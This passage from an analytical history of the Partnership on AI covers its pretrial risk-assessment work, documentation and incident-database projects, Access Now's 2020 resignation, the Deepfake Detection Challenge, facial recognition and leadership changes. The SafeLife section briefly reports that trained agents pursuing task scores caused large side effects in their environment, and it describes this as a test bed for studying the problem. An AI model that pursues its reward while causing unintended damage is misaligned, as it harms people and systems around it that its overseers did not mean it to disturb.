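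Four days later Arnold Ventures, a leading backer of pretrial tools, endorsed the principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), which also defended "validated, evidence-based" assessments. The foundation could apparently accept PAI's list without giving up the tools. PAI had foreseen the difficulty, since many of its members feared that governments would choose standards that were easy to meet. Wired called the standards unenforceable but said they might help companies ask themselves the right questions.

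In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame criticised the whole field much more harshly in The Intercept's *How Big Tech Manipulates Academia to Avoid Regulation*. In a passage that Kalbag reproduces, Ochigame concedes that some research on AI ethics is useful, but argues that most of the well-funded work suits the technology lobby because it favours voluntary or moderate adjustments over legal restrictions. This criticism partly fits PAI's report. PAI proposed conditions for using the tools instead of calling for a ban, and Arnold Ventures readily agreed. But several of the conditions, such as the refusal of trade secrets and the right to challenge a score, would need the force of law to work. PAI was asking governments to restrict themselves and their suppliers, which goes beyond voluntary adjustment.

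There seems to be no record of a jurisdiction dropping a tool from its courts because of the report. PAI used the analysis again in April 2020, after Attorney General William Barr told federal prisons to consider a score called PATTERN when deciding whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. An earlier version of PATTERN had put 30% of white men in the lowest risk category but only 7% of Black men. PAI's researchers objected that the score predicted arrests after release, not crimes committed at home in a pandemic. PAI later listed the researchers' paper under "impact" in its annual report, but did not say that Barr or the prisons had changed anything.

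### Documentation, side effects and incidents

PAI's technical projects gave developers something they could use without waiting for legislation. ABOUT ML, which began in 2019, aimed to make it normal for companies to document their machine learning systems. The documentation would record how a system should be used, so that a buyer or critic could tell when someone was using it for the wrong purpose. Researchers at Google and IBM had already proposed standard forms for this, and PAI brought companies, academics and advocates together to work out a common practice.

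According to the Partnership on AI (PAI), the National Security Council recommended ABOUT ML to Congress in March 2020 as a model for government agencies. PAI seems to have named the wrong body, since its link leads to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary advisory panel. The recommendation also does not show that any agency adopted ABOUT ML. PAI had presented the project as a way to close the gap between principles and practice, but in July 2026 its chief executive, Finlay, said that the field still lacked proof of "what good practice actually looks like". PAI is now building a Global AI Progress Hub where organisations will document what they do to make AI trustworthy. It is due to open to the public in spring 2027.

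SafeLife dealt with a narrower technical problem. A system that learns by earning points for a task has no reason to avoid damage that doesn't lower its score. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room, for example, might knock over a vase on the way. Carroll Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife at PAI as an environment to test for such side effects. It is based on the Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules make patterns of cells survive, spread or die. An agent moves through the grid, creating or removing patterns, and receives one score for its task and another for how much it disturbs everything else. The first agents they trained did well at the tasks but caused large side effects.

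In October 2020 PAI added a public leaderboard to SafeLife so that researchers could compare their methods. The environment let them measure a problem that they had mostly discussed through examples, though success in a grid of cells would not prove that a system was safe in a hospital or on a road. PAI's 2025 annual report does not mention SafeLife, but the organisation published three reports that year on the risks of AI agents, which can do unintended damage in real computer systems.

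PAI publicly launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports of cases where AI had caused or nearly caused harm. The database was modeled on aviation, where regulators have long recorded failures so that others can learn from them. Anyone can submit a report or search the collection. A product manager about to launch a translation service, for example, could find Incident 72, in which police reportedly arrested a man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

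The number of reports overstates the number of failures, because several news articles may describe the same event. The database also depends on what journalists and volunteers notice, so it cannot show how often AI systems fail or whether they are becoming safer. It is more useful as a collection of examples. PAI's researchers had looked for such a collection and found none. A representative of XPRIZE, a Partner that runs technology competitions, managed the database from the start. In 2022 it moved to a separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative.

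## Access Now's resignation, Lyons's reply and the change of director

On 13 October 2020 Access Now, an international group that defends human rights online, published a letter resigning from PAI after about a year as a Partner. VentureBeat called it a resignation in protest. In the letter, Access Now thanked PAI for "a good learning experience" but doubted that PAI was doing what its founders had set it up to do.

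### The letter

When Access Now joined PAI, it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harm to human rights. It considered ethical principles only a first step, which governments would have to back with existing law and new binding safeguards. Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now had contributed to the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, and the group saw PAI as a chance to continue that work on a larger scale. It also wanted a balance between business and civil society, which it thought would make the results more impartial.

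Some of this was optimistic, because PAI could not penalise its Partners. Access Now could reasonably hope to persuade companies there, but not to bind them.

A year later, Access Now made three complaints:

- Civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI.
- PAI had not changed the attitude of its member companies or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.
- Partners disagreed so radically that PAI's publications were not useful for Access Now's priorities.

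Access Now supported human rights impact assessments, which examine how a system would affect people's rights, and "red lines" that nobody may cross. It preferred these to approaches based on ethics or risk, and to "sandboxing", in which regulators let companies try out a product under supervision. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. It accepted that PAI's publications could not match these positions. The pandemic and the protests over racial justice had made the matter more urgent, and as more governments were becoming open to bans, Access Now preferred to put its effort into securing them. Its resignation was partly a decision about how to spend its time, and it might have left even if PAI had been doing well by its own standards.

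The complaint about civil society's role is the hardest to check, because Access Now gave no examples. Nonprofits made up more than half of the Partners, and outsiders were entitled to half the seats on the board. But a group can be a member, and even have allies on the board, without much influence on what PAI publishes.

### Lyons's reply

Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour, and that she hoped this work would produce results over the next year. She said PAI was a young nonprofit that had "just had program work for two years" and could not rush a process that sought consensus among so many different voices. Meaningful changes in industry practice, she said, would take more time. She called the experience a "learning journey", but said PAI had laid the groundwork and could already see incremental choices that companies had made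 because of their involvement.

The two years were roughly right, counting from the first Working Groups. But Access Now had said it found no change in the companies, and Lyons said it was too early to expect much. They largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether it was worth waiting.

If civil society's role was shrinking, though, another year of the same work would not have resolved the complaint about it. VentureBeat reported no reply from Lyons on this point.

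She offered two pieces of evidence that companies had changed. Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection contest that PAI oversaw. She also thought PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had "really influenced" how companies dealt with those problems internally, but she declined to name the companies or organisations that had taken part. She may have had good reason, as companies are probably more open about their faults in private. But nobody outside PAI can check whether an unnamed company changed, and Access Now, which had been a member for a year, had not been persuaded.

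VentureBeat also asked about how AI concentrates power in technology companies, which the letter had not mentioned. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives had just concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies, and that large technology companies had used AI to increase their advantage. All four were founders of PAI. Lyons said that PAI had produced no research on the subject and had no committee on it. Its closest work was its initiative on sharing the economic gains from AI.

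### The deepfake contest

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video of a real person doing or saying something that never happened. On 5 September 2019 Facebook, Microsoft, PAI and researchers from several universities announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that could spot such videos. Facebook (2019) committed more than $10 million and commissioned videos from paid actors so that it would not have to use its users' data. A new PAI committee was to oversee the contest's governance.

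The Partnership on AI called this independent oversight and said it would include deciding how to govern the competition and scoring the participants. But Facebook and Microsoft were among the committee's first members, so the company paying for the contest also helped to supervise it. By December the committee had a reasonable balance of nine members: Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, three news organisations and three nonprofits. PAI's *On AI & Media Integrity* now described the committee's work more modestly, saying it had guided the contest's governance and helped to shape the scoring, the leaderboard, the entry requirements and the rules on access to the finished software.

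It was hard to decide who should have access to the detection software. If anyone could use it, a fact-checker in a small newsroom could test a suspicious video, but a forger could also keep adjusting a fake until it passed. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, the human rights group, welcomed the chance to discuss such choices early and to consider people outside the United States and Europe. WITNESS had co-chaired PAI's earlier group on manipulated media with Facebook, so a civil society group had a substantial role, at least in this program.

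Entrants trained their software on 115,000 videos and could follow their scores on a public leaderboard. After the contest closed on 31 March 2020, the organisers tested the entries on 10,000 videos that no entrant had seen. Some came from the internet, and some had face filters or altered frame rates to make them harder to judge. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), published when the company was still called Facebook, counts 2,114 participants and 35,109 submitted models. The best public score was 82.56% accuracy, but the winner scored only 65.18% on the unseen videos, and the runner-up had been 37th on the public leaderboard. Many entries evidently did not generalise well from the fakes they were trained on to other fakes, and Facebook called detection an unsolved problem.

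Those percentages may not be the share of videos judged correctly. The organisers ranked entries by log loss, the average of −ln(*p*) across all videos, where *p* is the probability that the software gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and software that always answers "50%" scores 0.693. The winner scored 0.42798. Since e^−0.42798 is 0.6518, exactly the accuracy that Facebook reported, the company probably converted the score into a percentage instead of counting correct answers. If so, the winner may have judged more than 65% of the videos correctly. Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* complained that some of the main results were hard to interpret and found few new or useful insights in the contest.

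Facebook contributed money and, according to VentureBeat, Amazon's cloud business gave $1 million in computing credits. These contributions are weak evidence that PAI changed the companies. Facebook had an obvious interest in detecting fakes on its own platform, and it had already committed the money and decided to use actors when PAI announced that it was still assembling the committee.

PAI seems to have recognised that timing was a problem. It published a report on the contest in March 2020. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) includes PAI's advice to seek outside views early enough to influence the design of the data, and to allow time and money for this. PAI also recommended attacking detection software to find its weaknesses. Facebook later worked with three universities to test the winning models this way before releasing them. This could be an incremental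 choice of the kind Lyons had in mind, but Facebook did not credit PAI with the idea, and such testing is common in computer security.

Lyons's reply only partly answered Access Now's complaint about companies. Access Now wanted them to consult civil society systematically, and one committee on one project did not amount to that, even if PAI deserves credit for improving the contest.

### Facial recognition

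PAI held workshops on facial recognition between September 2019 and January 2020, with developers, critics and people from affected communities. The workshops led to PAI's *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), a guide for policymakers and the public, with an interactive graphic.

A facial recognition system turns a picture of a face into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face's features. It compares this with the templates of known people and gives each comparison a match score, typically from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the system reports a possible match. Verification compares a face with one stored identity, for example at a passport gate, while identification compares it with everyone in a database, as police might do to look for a suspect.

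A high score does not mean that a match is certain, and scores from Amazon's and Microsoft's systems are not comparable. People also have to choose the threshold. With a lower one, the system picks out more innocent people, and with a higher one it misses more of the people it is meant to find. Even a small error rate can affect many people. A camera that checks 100,000 passers-by against a police list and wrongly matches 0.1% of them will flag 100 innocent people.

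PAI thought lawmakers needed to understand all this before they made rules. It cited San Francisco, which had to amend its ban on facial recognition after accidentally outlawing the iPhones it gave to its own employees.

PAI's definition of facial recognition excluded software that infers someone's race, age or mood from their face, because such software does not identify anyone. This is a sensible technical distinction, but a law that banned facial recognition as PAI defined it would not cover that software.

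The guide includes questions for officials to ask about a system, but PAI put policy recommendations outside the guide's scope. PAI also stressed there that it was independent and made its own determinations, which was odd because it did not say whether anyone should use the technology.

In the Partnership on AI's press release for the guide, *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), Access Now called PAI's effort "an important contribution to the debate" but asked for red lines around uses that nobody should develop or deploy. Anna Bacciarelli of Amnesty International said in the same release that PAI's meetings had been critical to Amnesty's own analysis. By October, Access Now also wanted PAI to take a side.

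Lyons said that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact. She said it was not always in the best position to take a stance, but could keep the debate well informed and help its members talk directly to one another. She did not mention a conflict among the Partners, but VentureBeat pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, while the ACLU, Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported campaigns to ban it. This conflict very likely had some bearing on PAI's silence.

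PAI had previously opposed the use of existing risk-assessment tools to detain people before trial and urged governments to create special visas for AI researchers. Neither position threatened an obvious source of revenue for the founding companies, and the visas would have helped them hire. The case-by-case policy was defensible, since PAI could hardly bring sellers and critics together if it ruled against one side whenever they disagreed. But it also made PAI likely to stay silent on the questions that most divided its members. Access Now was right that PAI would not support its ban, and Lyons did not dispute this.

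The companies could also move faster than Lyons's reply implied. During the protests of June 2020, Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to American police. This was a bigger change than any Lyons cited for PAI, and she does not seem to have claimed credit for it.

The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation remained Partners. VentureBeat also named Amnesty and Human Rights Watch as members in October, but neither is on the list of Partners in the Partnership on AI's next annual report, dated February 2021. PAI did not explain their absence there, and they may have left before Access Now did.

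### The handover

On 16 December 2020, two months after Access Now's letter, *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (Lyons and Horvitz, 2020) announced that Lyons would step down on 31 January 2021. She said she was leaving to pursue a new opportunity and take time for personal commitments. She and Horvitz did not mention Access Now, and there is no evidence that its resignation was connected to her decision.

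Lyons wrote that PAI had gone from an experiment to "a lasting institution" and had influenced good outcomes in government, business and the nonprofit sector. She gave no examples of these outcomes, while Horvitz was more specific. The achievements they list in the statement include the studies of risk-assessment tools, the incident database, ABOUT ML and research on labels for manipulated media, but not the guide to facial recognition.

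The board had not yet begun searching for a permanent successor, and it chose Rebecca Finlay, one of its directors, to run PAI in the meantime. Finlay was a vice-president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a PAI Partner, where she had founded a program on AI and society. She kept her seat on the board. In her first annual report, she promised to renew PAI's strategic plan in consultation with the Partners.

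On 26 October 2021 (the press release is dated 27 October), after what it called an extensive international search, the Partnership on AI announced that Finlay would become its chief executive. Horvitz said in *Rebecca Finlay named as CEO* that the board's decision was unanimous. Finlay had already run PAI for almost nine months.

### Lyons and PAI since then

Lyons joined the bank JPMorgan Chase in January 2024 and became its global head of AI policy. Before that, she advised Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, on AI and geopolitics, and was an executive in residence at Zetta Venture Partners, an investment firm, according to her speaker biography for an MIT Technology Review event. At the bank she leads strategy on AI policy and helps manage the government relations department. JPMorganChase's *Our Team*, a 2026 page for the bank's geopolitics centre, lists her title as Global Head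 of Artificial Intelligence & Data Policy.

Finlay was still PAI's chief executive in late September 2026, when she discussed AI agents in GZERO Media's *How AI safety must evolve as agentic AI advances* (2026). In July she and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, had led the work on safe and trustworthy AI at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. They argued afterwards, in Finlay's *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), that developers should release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Such a rule would restrict several companies that fund PAI. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also asked for a trust fund to help poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups take part in such talks.
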